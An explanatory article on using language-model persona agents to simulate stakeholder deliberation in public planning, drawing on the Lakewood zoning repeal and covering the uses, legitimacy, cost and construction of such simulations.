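# Simulated stakeholder deliberation by AI agents in public planning: uses, tests and legitimacy

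## Public consultation and the idea of simulating it

In public consultation, a public body invites the people a proposal would affect to comment on it before the body decides. Town planning relies on it heavily. A council that wants to rezone a district, or a transit agency that wants to move its bus routes, publishes a draft, takes comments, holds a hearing and then votes. In the past few years researchers have begun to simulate parts of this process with software. In a simulated stakeholder deliberation, agents built on language models (the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) play the residents, business owners and officials whom a plan affects. They discuss the plan, object to it and sometimes vote on it. The possible uses of such a simulation depend on what real consultation does.

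### One rezoning, from draft to repeal

Lakewood, Colorado, a city of 157,000 people just west of Denver, spent 2025 rewriting its zoning code, the local law that sets what owners may build on their land. The old code allowed only single-family houses and accessory dwelling units (small second homes on the same lot) in most residential areas (The Colorado Sun, 2026). The new code would have let owners build duplexes, triplexes and other multi-unit housing there, up to three floors and 5,000 square feet in the lowest-density districts. Supporters wanted cheaper starter homes, and council members also said that new state housing laws left them little choice. Opponents worried about parking, property values and the character of their streets.

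The City of Lakewood began consulting the public well before there was a draft zoning code to debate. A zoning code puts into effect a comprehensive plan, which is a long-range statement of goals. The code is enforceable law, while the plan is advisory, as the May issue of the City of Lakewood's *Looking at Lakewood* (2025) explained to residents. According to the City of Lakewood's *Planning Process*, the city mailed a four-question survey about the plan to about 85,000 addresses in January 2024 and got 2,147 replies, or roughly 2.5%. Staff ran open houses and booths at city events, and a partner organisation did 40 hours of outreach to Spanish speakers. The council also appointed 47 volunteers to advisory groups, where they spent a combined 1,000 hours or so reviewing draft text. The advantage of consulting people this early is that nothing is fixed yet, so their comments can still change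 the proposal. But they are answering questions about vision and values, and a homeowner who would oppose a fourplex next door may find nothing to object to in a vision statement.

Formal comment began once the code had been drafted. The draft, nearly 400 pages long, reached the council in February 2025, according to The Denver Gazette's *Lakewood zoning petitions deemed sufficient, may lead to special election*. The city put it online, and in the July issue of the City of Lakewood's *Looking at Lakewood* (2025), Mayor Wendi Strom was still asking residents to read it and write in. Lakewood's planning commission reviews such proposals alongside the council. Residents can send the commission written comments until 5 pm on the day before a hearing, and after that can speak or hand in their text at the hearing, according to the City of Lakewood's *Planning Commission Meetings*. Other cities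 follow much the same order. In Raleigh, North Carolina, the council must schedule its own hearing within 60 days of receiving the planning commission's recommendation, and it can then decide, defer or send the case to a committee, according to the City of Raleigh's *Rezoning Process*.

Lakewood's council held its first hearing on the zoning code on 25 August 2025. More than 40 people spoke, most of them in favour, and parking took up much of the evening, according to The Denver Gazette's *Parking topic of concern as Lakewood ponders zoning changes* (2025). Some comments included information that a planner might not have. Karin Schantz wrote on the city's website that many older neighbourhoods have narrow streets and no sidewalks, so people walk in the road, and she asked the city to require more parking there. By mid-September, 76 people had spoken, according to Rocky Mountain PBS's *As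 Lakewood passes ambitious zoning reforms, neighbors debate the city's future*. Roger Low, a council member who backed the code, said that most of the residents who had come or written to him backed it too. The council had split the code into four ordinances and passed the last on 13 October.

Unlike many places, Lakewood has a charter that lets residents petition for a referendum on a law the council has just passed. They must collect signatures equal to 3% of registered voters, which in this case was 3,517. The city clerk, Robb (2026), found in *Final Determination of Sufficiency for Referendum Petitions Against City Ordinances* that the petitions against all four ordinances had enough signatures. The council then had to repeal the ordinances or call an election, and it called an election. On 7 April 2026 voters cast 35,760 ballots, and a little over 62% chose repeal on each of the four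 questions, according to the official count in the City of Lakewood's *April 7 Special Election* (2026). Voters in Greeley, also in Colorado, had repealed a zoning ordinance in February, according to the Colorado Municipal League's *Spring 2026 municipal election results* (2026).

A bus network redesign usually goes through the same stages, but without the referendum. The Metropolitan Transportation Authority (MTA), which runs New York's buses and subways, began redesigning the routes of Queens in April 2019 and published a draft that December. The pandemic stopped public work for 18 months. According to the timeline in the MTA's *Queens Bus Network Redesign* (2024), the agency withdrew the first draft in December 2021, issued a new one in March 2022 and released a proposed final plan in late 2023. By the time its board approved the network in January 2025, the MTA had held over 250 events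 and received more than 18,000 comments. Riders could object at every stage, and their objections could change the draft, but the board made the final decision.

### What collecting opinions, deliberating and voting each add

The number of speakers on each side at Lakewood's hearings was a poor guide to the referendum, which went the other way. Part of the reason may be who attended. Livable Lakewood, a residents' group in favour of the code, had organised people to come and speak. CBS News' *Some members of Colorado community push back on zoning overhaul* quoted Donna Hopkins, an opponent, as saying there was "a large silent majority that is not being represented here". But the April vote came more than six months after the August hearing, following a hard campaign, and some residents may have changed their minds or first heard of the code in that time. The public record is not enough to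 distinguish between these explanations.

A public hearing mostly serves to collect opinions, along with the facts and reasons behind them, so it can be useful even when the people who attend don't represent the city. For example, a resident can tell planners that a street has no sidewalk, whether or not anyone shares her other views. But to learn what share of a city holds a view, a researcher needs a sample that resembles the city, normally a random one, and people who choose to attend a meeting or return a survey don't form such a sample.

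In deliberation, people learn about a question, hear reasons from others who disagree, respond to them, and may change their views. Theorists expect this to lead participants to more considered judgments and to show everyone else where the disagreement lies, according to the literature summary in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026). Council hearings usually involve little deliberation, because speakers address the council one after another and nobody has to respond to the previous speaker.

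Voting settles the matter and gives every voter the same weight, however articulate. It also confers authorisation, meaning that people give someone the standing to speak or decide for them. Lakewood's voters had authorised a council to make zoning law, and in April 2026 they reversed one of its decisions. But a ballot does not record voters' reasons. The roughly 22,000 votes for repeal could not show whether residents objected to duplexes, to the size of the package or to the council. Council members spent the next two months meeting constituents to find out. Westword's *Lakewood zoning saga continues, with promises to collaborate* reported four themes from those meetings: distrust of the city government, a wish for smaller changes over time, support for growth near transit, and attachment to the character of existing neighbourhoods.

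Mini-publics are meant to combine deliberation with a fair cross-section of the public. A mini-public is a group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, who study a question, discuss it with the help of facilitators and make recommendations. Citizens' juries and citizens' assemblies are examples. So is the deliberative poll, which surveys its members before and after they deliberate to show organisers how opinion changed. South Korea held one in 2017 on whether to go ahead with two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Lakewood's advisory groups did some of the same work, but their members had volunteered and the council had picked them, so nobody could take their views as a sample of the city's. Mini-publics take time and money, which limits how often a public body can run one and how many people it can include. Simulation is supposed to fill in where a mini-public is impractical. For example,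 a city could hardly convene an assembly for each of four zoning ordinances, let alone for every redraft.

### Language models, persona agents and the shared transcript

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers first train it to predict a very large body of writing, from which it picks up grammar, facts and many patterns of argument. They then train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, and on people's ratings of its output, so that it answers helpfully instead of just continuing the text. *Large Language Model Powered Intelligent Urban Agents* (Han, Ning and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such systems in city management, describes both steps. The second step matters here because a model trained to be agreeable and reasonable remains so even when asked to play an angry neighbour.

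A persona agent is a language model instructed to speak, answer or vote as a particular person or group. The instruction may be a single line (a retired homeowner in Lakewood) or several pages of biography. Often the same model is used for all the personas, and only the description changes. When the agent for the retired homeowner complains about parked cars, the model is drawing on text by and about homeowners, along with any details in the instruction.

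The discussion itself is a simple piece of bookkeeping. A language model takes in text and gives back text, so the organiser's program keeps a running transcript and passes it round:

1. The program sends the first agent its persona, the proposal and an empty transcript, and adds the agent's reply to the transcript under its name.
2. The second agent receives its own persona, the same proposal and the transcript with the first speech in it. The program adds its reply too.
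3. When every agent has spoken once, a round is over. In the next round each agent reads the whole record, including its own earlier turns, and speaks again.

Jang and colleagues used this scheme with six agents speaking in random order over three rounds, for eighteen speeches in total. They asked each agent the policy question privately before the discussion and after every round, and kept the answers out of the transcript so that the other agents could not react to them. An agent "changes its mind" when its private answer differs after the transcript has grown. The change alone does not show whether another agent's argument caused it.

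A run is one complete execution of the simulation, from the first speech to the last answer. Models normally generate text with some randomness, so a second run with the same personas and proposal can go differently and end with a different majority. A city holds one hearing on a draft, or perhaps four, but it can run a simulated hearing a hundred times overnight. It then has to decide how to interpret outcomes that may differ from run to run.

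### Where the idea came from

Planners have used computer models for decades. Han and colleagues describe rule-based programs from the 1980s, such as ESSAS, that helped planners judge whether a parcel of land suited a given use, and later systems that learned by trial and error to lay out roads and facilities efficiently. These programs dealt with land, regulations and traffic, but they could not predict what a resident would say at a hearing.

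Two papers from 2023 supplied the missing methods. In *Out of One, Many*, Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, a language model from 2020, short life stories based on the demographic details of real respondents to American surveys, and compared its answers with the respondents' own. Some of the overall patterns matched. In *Generative Agents*, Joon Sung Park and colleagues created 25 characters with written memories who lived in a small game-like town, made plans and talked to each other. One character started with the idea of giving a Valentine's Day party, and news of it spread by conversation. By 2024 researchers had combined these methods in the first planning systems, where agents playing a planner and residents discussed land use in a neighbourhood.

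Argyle's simulated respondents could be checked against real people, but they never met each other. Park's characters met constantly, but there was no real town to compare them with, so the test was whether their behaviour was believable. A planning simulation combines the two approaches, so it has to be tested on whether its agents hold the opinions that the real residents hold and whether they influence one another as residents would. The models of 2023 are long out of date, and results from GPT-3 are weak evidence of what a current system can do, but both questions still apply. Jang and colleagues built their 2026 experiments, which ran on much newer models, around these two questions.

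### Two senses of legitimacy

While Lakewood's council was still voting, a resident named Bonnie Nguyen told it that passing the code without putting it on the ballot was "fundamentally undemocratic", The Denver Gazette reported. She was making an argument about normative legitimacy, which is a decision's actual claim to be accepted by those it binds. The council could answer that voters had elected it and that it had held its hearings. After the referendum, Strom said of the meetings with constituents that "process and trust issues came out, probably, in every conversation", according to Westword. He was reporting on perceived legitimacy, which is whether those people regard the decision as rightly made. A city can have either kind of legitimacy without the other. A survey can measure perceived legitimacy, but only argument can settle whether a decision is normatively legitimate.

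The referendum did not end the dispute about legitimacy, either. Turnout was about 32% of registered voters, according to Frommer (2026) in *Low-turnout special election rolls back Lakewood zoning reform*, so roughly one registered voter in five voted to repeal the code. Frommer had favoured the code, as had Sophia Mayott-Guerrero, a former council member. The Colorado Sun quoted her as saying on election night that the people who stood to gain from it were those "systematically left out of the democratic process". Both were on the losing side and had reason to make these points. Still, a legally final vote can leave open whether the right people were heard, and people who wanted to live in Lakewood but could not yet afford to had no vote.

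A planning body considering a simulation therefore has to decide which purposes of consultation it wants the simulation to serve. It might want to hear about the streets without sidewalks before the draft goes out. This use is argument surfacing, which means finding reasons and objections for people to examine, without claiming how many hold them. One good objection that staff had missed would justify the effort, even if the agent that raised it resembled nobody in Lakewood. Or the body might want to know in August that 62% will vote for repeal in April. This use is population simulation, which estimates what a real population thinks or would come to think, and its value depends on how closely it matches real people. Jang and colleagues argue that the two uses need different tests. Consultation also gives residents a hearing and gives the council the authority to act, and it is not obvious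 that even a perfectly accurate simulation could do either.

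## What a planning body could use a simulation for, and what it saves

The more a planning body wants a simulation to stand in for residents, the more the simulation has to get right. Persona agents could help train the people who chair public meetings, look for objections to a draft, compare several drafts, represent groups that did not attend, forecast a vote, or replace consultation altogether. Computing often costs less than a dollar per simulated discussion. Data about real residents, checking and staff time cost far more, and those costs grow the more the city wants to claim from the results.

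### Six uses, in order of how much they claim

Facilitators learn through practice, but groups of real people are hard to assemble for it. In *The Case for Using Generative AI to Run Deliberation Simulations*, an essay in the Journal of Deliberative Democracy, Rountree and Gastil propose that trainees practise on simulated groups. The trainee interrupts the discussion with a question or a ruling, and the model continues from there. Afterwards the agents answer a survey about how fair the session was, and the trainee can run the same group again with a different approach. The agents can be unlike anyone in Lakewood, but they need to be difficult in the ways that real people are, by rambling, interrupting or going silent. The essay's sample discussion, about mental health in schools, is not encouraging on this point, because the characters take turns neatly and often begin by agreeing with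 the previous speaker. Rountree and Gastil acknowledge that real conversation is messier.

A planning body could also use a simulation to try out a consultation tool, which likewise requires only a small claim about what the simulation can do. *Generative AI in Participatory Urban Planning* describes a proof of concept in Turku, Finland, where agents playing residents and experts evaluated a digital planning tool.

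Finding objections before a draft goes out is somewhat more demanding, because the simulation has to turn up points that staff missed without adding too many useless ones. It doesn't have to be right every time, because staff can check its claims, for example by looking at a map when an agent complains that a street has no sidewalk. *Before It Goes Public*, published in September 2026 by GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, describes such a tool for government announcements. The app, Echo, shows a draft to personas that the team built from transcripts of real focus groups. In one test, the draft announced $2 billion to help employers raise low wages. The persona of a small-business owner objected to the cost and the regulatory burden, much as employers had in earlier focus groups. Another persona asked what would change once the three years of funding ended. Clearer wording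 might deal with the owner's objection, but the question about funding concerns the policy itself, so officials would have to take it to whoever designed the scheme.

To compare drafts, a council needs simulated reactions that rank them as residents would, but the approval levels need not be accurate. If the agents' approval of every draft is 15 points higher than residents', the draft residents like best still ranks first. The comparison fails when the error differs between drafts, for example if the model's training biases its agents toward apartments near transit and only one draft includes them. *AGORA* (2026) presents a transit-planning simulation in which agents criticise, vote on and revise proposals. Its stated goal is "controlled sensitivity analysis, not behavioral realism", which means changing one input at a time to see how much the outcome changes.

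Using a simulation to speak for people who did not come, such as renters or recent immigrants, is riskier because they are not there to correct it. A mistake could leave a council believing it has heard from renters, which is more serious than a planner losing a morning to a mistaken complaint about sidewalks. Rountree and Gastil would allow simulated voices only when little is at stake, and never as a way to avoid recruiting the group itself. Their example is a classroom exercise in a community where everyone is much alike. The PSC, a consultancy that works with public bodies, suggests a milder version, in which officials build agents from real consultation responses and consult those agents as the policy develops. Officials could then ask some of the real respondents whether the agents have their views right.

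A forecast has to get the numbers right. To predict in August how Lakewood would vote on repeal in April, a simulation would have needed to correctly estimate who would vote, what they would think by then and how a campaign that had not yet happened would affect them. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that AI survey samples have so far reproduced public opinion poorly, even without a campaign to predict.

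To replace consultation with a simulation, a planning body would need an accurate forecast, the local facts that only residents have, and an answer to residents who say nobody asked them. Few people propose this outright. A project at the MIT Media Lab comes close. Its description refers to turning public engagement into "an ongoing simulation of reasoning" and calls the result an "efficient consensus machine" for residents, developers and policymakers.

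### An emergency, and a council with no money

Rountree and Gastil illustrate the value of speed with an imagined health official in New Zealand. The World Health Organization has just warned of a virus that mostly resembles COVID-19 but differs in some worrying ways. The official had already run practice deliberations and improved the descriptions of the country's communities. The official adds the details of the new virus and within minutes has a transcript of agents arguing about quarantine, travel and contact tracing. The model drafts a five-page summary, which the official spends an hour editing. The summary then goes to real communities, which send back informal comments within the first 72 hours.

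In this example the agents give people something concrete to react to, and the official's evidence about public feeling still comes from the people who respond. Planning departments seldom have to decide anything in three days, except perhaps after a flood or a bridge closure, but they could follow the same order, running a simulated discussion first and turning to real readers straight after it.

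The two scholars insist throughout that simulation should complement human deliberation, but one use they suggest seems to replace it. They would not let a model make policy choices and, following the political philosopher Cristina Lafont, they call full substitution an "anti-democratic shortcut". Yet in a short passage on further applications, they suggest using simulations "in lieu of advisory minipublics", so that "cash-strapped local governments" could have the benefits of a citizens' assembly without the expense.

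Much of a mini-public's effect is on its own members. Rountree and Gastil cite research in which people came away from deliberation knowing more about the issue and trusting politics more, and they accept that agents talking to agents cannot have that effect. Simulations could also displace real assemblies. The best defence of simulation is that a poor council was never going to convene a real assembly, but once a simulated one is available for the price of a restaurant meal, a finance officer has a new reason to refuse the money for a real one. eWEEK's *The Quiet Rise of Synthetic Public Opinion in Government* (2025) warns that budget pressure could crowd out real engagement in this way. Real assemblies would then be limited to rich towns, with simulations replacing them in poor ones.

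Rountree and Gastil also offer no evidence that the advice would be similar to that of human groups. They tried their prompts on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and left the comparison with human groups to later research. A council with no money could still use a simulation to look for objections, but describing the result as a list of objections would be easier to justify than describing it as the findings of an assembly.

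### Matching the evidence to the stakes

*Fake Plastic Voters* (Novelli, Argota Sánchez-Vaquerizo and colleagues, 2026) offers a more exact way to decide when a simulation is good enough. It addresses political parties, which use focus groups of about six to ten people to learn how voters talk about an issue and to test campaign messages. Its decision matrix combines the focus group's purpose, the harm a wrong answer could do, and how firmly real data or real people anchor the simulation.

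Purpose comes first. Sometimes a party wants to watch people work out what they think, for instance how voters in a declining town come to see a factory closure as a betrayal. Novelli and colleagues call this meaning-making, and for it they require a real group however low the stakes. Language-model agents tend to agree too readily, to drift from their assigned character towards the model's usual manner, and to leave out minority views, which are the very things an observer would be there to see. At other times a party only wants to choose between slogans or see how a message holds up under attack. For this kind of decision support they accept simulation, within limits that depend on the risk and on the grounding. They rank grounding on five levels:

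- **G0:** agents that have only a prompt to go on
- **G1:** agents built from data about real people, such as survey answers
- **G2:** agents of either kind, plus a quick round with real people to correct them
- **G3:** real people in a session with some agents, or with an AI moderator
- **G4:** a fully human group, with AI assisting the researchers

At the top two levels, the grade is higher because real people are involved, not because the data is better. So the advice to use more grounding as the stakes rise partly means simulating less.

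The table below gives Novelli and colleagues' requirements for decision support. The column of planning examples is an addition to their matrix.

| Risk | What Novelli and colleagues require | A possible planning equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox (R0): internal learning only | G0 or G1 | Staff look for objections to an early draft |
| Operational (R1): real but limited and fairly reversible choices | G1 or G2 | Staff choose which of three drafts to put out for comment |
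| High stakes (R2): errors spread widely and cost a lot | At least G2, and live groups or experiments before acting | Staff cite the result in advice to a council about to vote on a zoning code |

Novelli and colleagues also work through an invented campaign. Agents built from data on swing voters rank message A first, B second and C a distant third. Three live groups then respond most warmly to B and doubt A's credibility for reasons the agents had not raised. The party chooses B, simulates an opponent's attacks on it, finds it weak on cost, rewrites it and tests the new version on another live group before buying advertisements. The party is more cautious than the matrix requires, since it brings in real voters at the operational stage, where G2 would have been enough.

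A party that misjudges a slogan mostly harms itself, while a council that misjudges a zoning code harms residents and would-be residents who had no say in how it used the simulation. That is a reason to place the same task one level higher on the risk scale when it is used in planning. The search for objections is also hard to place. Novelli and colleagues permit simulations to generate hypotheses in the sandbox, but consider them poor substitutes for groups meant to discover what matters to people in the first place. The difference may be whether staff can check the result. They can check a map for a missing sidewalk, however crude the agent that mentioned it, but only long-time homeowners can confirm an agent's explanation of why they care about the character of their street.

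The thresholds come from principles of risk-based regulation and known failures of language models. Novelli and colleagues did not test them in practice, so the matrix is a starting point, and a city might find G2 too strict for one task and too lax for another.

### What a simulated discussion costs

Suppliers of language models charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. Suppose that six agents speak three times each, at 330 tokens (about 250 words) a turn, and that the persona and proposal together make a brief of 1,000 tokens. Each agent reads the brief and the whole transcript before it speaks, so the first speaker reads 1,000 tokens and the last reads 6,610. For *n* turns of *t* tokens each and a brief of *b* tokens, the reading adds up to

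$$nb + t\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

which here is 18 × 1,000 + 330 × 153, or about 68,000 tokens. The agents write about 6,000. If a city ran 83 such rooms, it would have 498 agents, who would read 5.7 million tokens and write 0.5 million.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it charged $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. At those rates, one room costs 49 cents and all 83 cost about $41. Prices differ between models and change often, but even at ten times the rate the total would be around $400. If the city also polls every agent privately before the discussion and after each round, as Jang and colleagues did, the agents must reread the transcript for each poll, which roughly doubles the total to $80. Twelve agents in a room instead of six would read about three and a half times as much text in total, because there are twice as many turns and the transcript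 is much longer by the later ones. Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and suppliers charge for that text too.

Real consultation costs far more and takes far longer than a simulation. Climate Assembly UK, which House of Commons committees commissioned, brought 108 people together over six weekends in 2020 on a budget of about £520,000. The MTA's redesign of the Queens bus network took nearly six years from launch to board approval. Even a round of focus groups can take months to recruit, run and analyse, according to GovTech Singapore.

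Officials then have to read what people send in. Greater Cambridge Shared Planning's *Development of AI for Public Engagement and Consultations* mentions more than 9,500 responses to one consultation on a local plan, the document that sets out where an English district will allow building. Staff can spend weeks sorting such responses before analysis begins, according to *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026), from England's planning ministry, MHCLG. The UK's technology department thinks software that does the sorting could save £20 million a year across government, Dunton (2025) reported in *Civil service AI tool for consultation analysis passes first public test*. A Government Transformation headline puts the potential saving in staff time at 75,000 workdays (*Government trials AI to cut £20m Consultation costs and save 75,000 workdays*).

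Subtracting $41 from any of these figures gives a real saving only if the city stops consulting the public. The budget of a citizens' assembly pays for random selection, expert witnesses, travel and people's time, and the simulation reproduces only the discussion. A simulated hearing also does not reduce the number of letters that arrive after the draft comes out. If the city still consults the public, a simulation saves money when it prevents an expensive mistake, such as a draft that the agency has to withdraw or an ordinance that voters repeal, and nobody can know in advance whether it will.

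Reading the simulation's output would also add to its cost. The 83 rooms produce about 370,000 words, which a planner reading 250 words a minute would need 25 hours to read. At $50 an hour, that comes to $1,250, or thirty times the computing bill. Another model could summarise the transcripts, but somebody would have to check the summary. The British government's experience with real responses suggests that checking could take most of the time. Its Consult tool sorted more than 50,000 responses in two hours for £240, and experts then spent 22 hours verifying the results, according to Public Sector Executive's *Government AI Tool delivering efficiency improvements*.

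Grounding and validation cost even more. If a city paid 500 residents $20 each to answer a survey for comparison with the agents' answers, the payments alone would be $10,000. Agents modelled on particular residents require long interviews or detailed records, as well as consent and secure storage. Novelli and colleagues say the most elaborate versions, which stay linked to the real person and update as that person's views change, are still prohibitively expensive. A city can skip most of this spending if it only wants to find objections, but a forecast requires a survey, so the simulation then costs about as much as an ordinary opinion survey.

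### What cheap repetition allows

Planners can revise a draft several times before they ask anyone to attend a meeting, because the computing costs so little. In ordinary consultation each revision requires another round, and in Queens the rounds took years. A simulation can fit a comparable cycle into a week. Suppose Lakewood's staff had shown agents a draft that allowed triplexes with no parking requirement. Some agents might have objected that people on streets without sidewalks already walk around parked cars. If staff had added a parking requirement for those streets and run the discussion again, an agent playing a small builder might have pointed out that two extra spaces would use up the yard and make the triplex impossible. Staff might then have tried one space, or a sidewalk fund. The city's open house could have focused on the trade-off between parking and housing, which residents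 are better placed to judge than staff.

GovTech Singapore describes the goal as "sharper focus groups, not fewer conversations". Novelli and colleagues see another advantage in being able to change one thing and keep everything else the same. A real group that has discussed one draft can't come to the next one fresh, but a program can give the same six personas the same brief with one clause changed. Because runs differ by chance, one run per draft is not enough. With 20 runs for each of four drafts, staff can see whether results differ more between two drafts than they usually do between runs of a single draft. At 49 cents a run, the comparison costs about $39. The low price also makes it easy to repeat a simulation until it gives a convenient answer and report only that run, so a city needs rules about which runs it discloses.

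Additional runs produce fewer and fewer new ideas. Novelli and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which simulated focus groups kept repeating the same opinions, and the number of distinct ideas soon levelled off. Current models may do better, but agents built on the same model share its gaps. If snow clearance doesn't come up in the first ten runs, it may not come up in the next seventy either. A draft that staff revise until the agents stop objecting may satisfy the agents without addressing the concerns of real stakeholders.

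Repeated simulation can also work against the public. A planning team that has taken a draft through eight simulated rounds will have grown attached to it and will have an answer ready for most of what residents say. The team may then hear a familiar objection as one it has already dealt with, even when the resident means something different. To guard against this, the team can publish the draft together with the options it considered and dropped. It can also run the simulation before writing the first draft, on the questions the city plans to ask residents, and then put those questions to residents.

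Novelli and colleagues warn that staff who always use quick simulations will gradually get out of practice with real people. Learning to tell polite agreement from real support, or to notice when a silence matters, takes years of meetings. They concede that an organisation with no tradition of this kind of work has less to lose, and might even gain some qualitative evidence where it had none. Many small planning departments are probably in that position.

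### What governments and suppliers do now

Most of the AI that governments use in consultation analyses what real people have written and doesn't simulate respondents, though it can misinterpret a comment. In 2025 the UK government first used its Consult tool on a live consultation, the Scottish Government's on non-surgical cosmetic procedures. DSIT's *Government-built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* reports that Scottish officials also read every response, and that their results matched the tool's most of the time. The UK transport department expects a similar tool to save up to £4 million a year, according to Think Digital Partners' *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* (2026). In planning, MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes a pilot in which AI helps officers group and summarise comments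 on local plans.

Government use of persona agents is harder to find. According to the eWEEK article, public institutions are "increasingly turning to AI" to anticipate how communities will react to policies, including zoning reforms, but it names no agency that does so. Singapore's Echo is a documented case, though it tests announcements rather than plans. GovTech tells officers to treat its output as "hypotheses, not conclusions". The Turku project tested a planning tool, not a plan.

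Suppliers propose more ambitious uses. Electric Twin, a British company, sells what it calls synthetic audiences, which answer survey questions as a given population would. Its co-founder Ben Warner, a former adviser to Boris Johnson, argues in Government Transformation's *Permission to go* that ministries could use them to explore policy ideas and their side effects before committing to anything. He recalls working on climate policy in Downing Street with no survey data on many questions and no time to collect any. He says it is still very difficult to sell to the British government, and blames procurement rules.

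The accuracy figures come from the company itself, and they vary. The interview gives 96% accuracy at 100,000 times the speed of a traditional survey. A job advertisement, Electric Twin's *Insight Analyst* (2026), gives 95% at 10,000 times the speed and cites independent academic research with Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics. Muthukrishna is also the company's scientific adviser, according to Research Live's *Electric Twin raises $10m in funding round*.

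Greenbook's *Electric Twin*, the company's entry in a trade directory, gives the figure as "Up to 96% (1-MAE)", where MAE is mean absolute error, normally the average gap between the simulated percentages and the real ones. If agents had put support for repeal in Lakewood at 58% when the true figure was 62%, the gap would have been four points and the score 96%. But poor guesses also score well. Guessing 50–50 would have scored 88% in Lakewood without indicating which side would win. On a question with five possible answers, whose true shares are 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10%, a guess of 20% for each scores 94%. Before giving any weight to such a score, a planning body should ask how much better the agents did than a simple guess, and on which questions.

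In a larger comparison published in July 2026, researchers from the London School of Economics and New York University gave the same questionnaire to Electric Twin's agents and to 7,755 people in the UK, recruited through seven online sampling services. *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that the agents' results closely matched those of the human panels. That is better evidence than a company's own percentage, but people in online panels have signed up for surveys or clicked on an advertisement, so matching them does not show that the agents would match a city's residents. The study also compared only questionnaire answers, whereas a planning simulation depends on what agents say to one another.

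The New Statesman (2026) reported that a figure in a March 2026 Axios article, on how many people trust their doctors and nurses, came from simulated respondents created by Aaru, a New York start-up. A planning department may therefore come across simulated residents before it decides whether to create any, for instance when a developer claims that most of the neighbourhood supports a project. The department can start by asking how many real people were surveyed.

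## Building the simulated stakeholders and running their discussion

Before any agent speaks, a planning body has to decide which parties to include, what to base each agent on, what to tell the agents about the plan, who speaks when, who revises the plan afterwards and what records to keep. Two systems from February 2024 reflect nearly opposite choices. Zhou and Jin (2024), in *Large Language Model for Participatory Urban Planning*, redesigned two districts of Beijing with 1,000 resident agents in each, and gave every agent only a few lines of background. Gao, Xu and Dao (2024), in *Multi-Generative Agent Collective Decision-Making in Urban Planning*, had eight agents based on local interviews argue about one site in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The models behind both (GPT-3.5 and early versions of GPT-4) are obsolete, but a city building a simulation now faces the same choices.

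### The list of affected parties

Zhou and Jin's system had only two kinds of agent, a planner and residents. The two districts, Huilongguan and Dahongmen, have about 158,000 people between them. Zhou and Jin kept the housing and the main green spaces and treated everything else as vacant land, although Dahongmen was full of shops, warehouses and rental compounds. No agent played a trader, a landlord or a developer, so the residents in the published examples ask for clinics and recreation areas without hearing from anyone who would have to pay for them or move to make way for them. Zhou and Jin acknowledge that they left out ownership and development costs.

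Gao and colleagues had a broader list: a student, an employee, a resident, a local business, an urban planner, the university's property managers, a developer and an advocate for people on low incomes. This list is good for finding arguments but would be poor for estimating support, because a single agent stands for all the residents and another for one landowner. *Intelli-Planner* (Yong, Wang and Sun, 2026) limits the list to a resident, a developer and the government, partly to save money, which leaves no way for a renter and a homeowner to disagree.

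A city can check its list against a past dispute. Lakewood's staff could ask which agent would have had a reason to make each comment on the 2025 zoning code. Karin Schantz's comment about streets without sidewalks needs an agent who lives on such a street, since a generic homeowner might never bring it up. People who would like to live in Lakewood but can't afford to are unlikely to appear in that record, so staff would have to add agents for them.

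### Grounding and personas

The least grounded agents have only a prompt. Yong and colleagues tell their resident agent to act as a city resident and judge whether the plan meets residents' daily needs. Everything else the agent expresses about residents comes from the model's training.

A better method is to build the agents from population statistics. Zhou and Jin drew each agent's sex, age, education and family size from census data, had GPT turn these into a short description, and gave the agent a random home address in a residential area. They also added agents with special circumstances, including 10 elderly people living alone, 10 families with a sick member and 50 families with children at school. Census data don't include what residents think of their district, so the model still has to guess each agent's opinions from its profile.

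Gao and colleagues started from interviews with people in Kendall Square, the part of Cambridge around the site. Prompt length limits at the time forced them to condense the interviews into a few sentences per agent, and they warn that researchers' own bias can enter at that point. An agent is most closely grounded in a real person when it is given that person's full interview or survey record, with their consent. Gao and colleagues think consent may be an issue even for agents modelled on an expert's published opinions. The MIT Media Lab project aims to capture how people reason as well as what they answer, so that the agents can be updated later.

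Novelli and colleagues' scale would put census profiles, condensed interviews and full personal records all at G1, so a council told only that the agents are "G1" should ask what data each agent had.

The persona's wording matters as much as the data. Gao and colleagues wrote each persona in five parts: the role, demographic details, daily life and values, the task, and the format of the reply. The student, for example, is a man in his twenties from Singapore who walks to campus, comes home late, and sometimes feels unsafe because of homeless people in a nearby square. In the task part, they told every agent to judge the plan by how it would benefit that agent.

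A persona can easily contain the answer the simulation is supposed to find. Gao and colleagues note that their low-income advocate rated low-income housing highly, as they expected, but an agent with that role could hardly have done otherwise. It is safer to describe a person's circumstances and leave the opinion out. A persona can also have too little effect on what the agent says. To check for this, staff can hide the names in a transcript and ask a colleague to match speeches to personas. If the colleague can't do it, the agents sound too alike to represent different stakeholders.

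### What the agents know about the plan

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (2025) is about emergency planning for a crowded stadium, but its list of the information to give each agent is useful here too. Each agent receives personal information such as its accessibility needs, social information such as messages from its group, and information about its surroundings. For a zoning agent, the surroundings include what the draft would allow on its street. In the stadium simulation, a language model decides what each agent does and says, and a conventional program moves the agent around the stadium.

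Zhou and Jin showed each simulated resident only the areas within 500 metres of home, with each area's present use, distance and direction. That suits deciding where to put a school, but for a zoning code it would leave out a lot, because property taxes and traffic affect people across the city.

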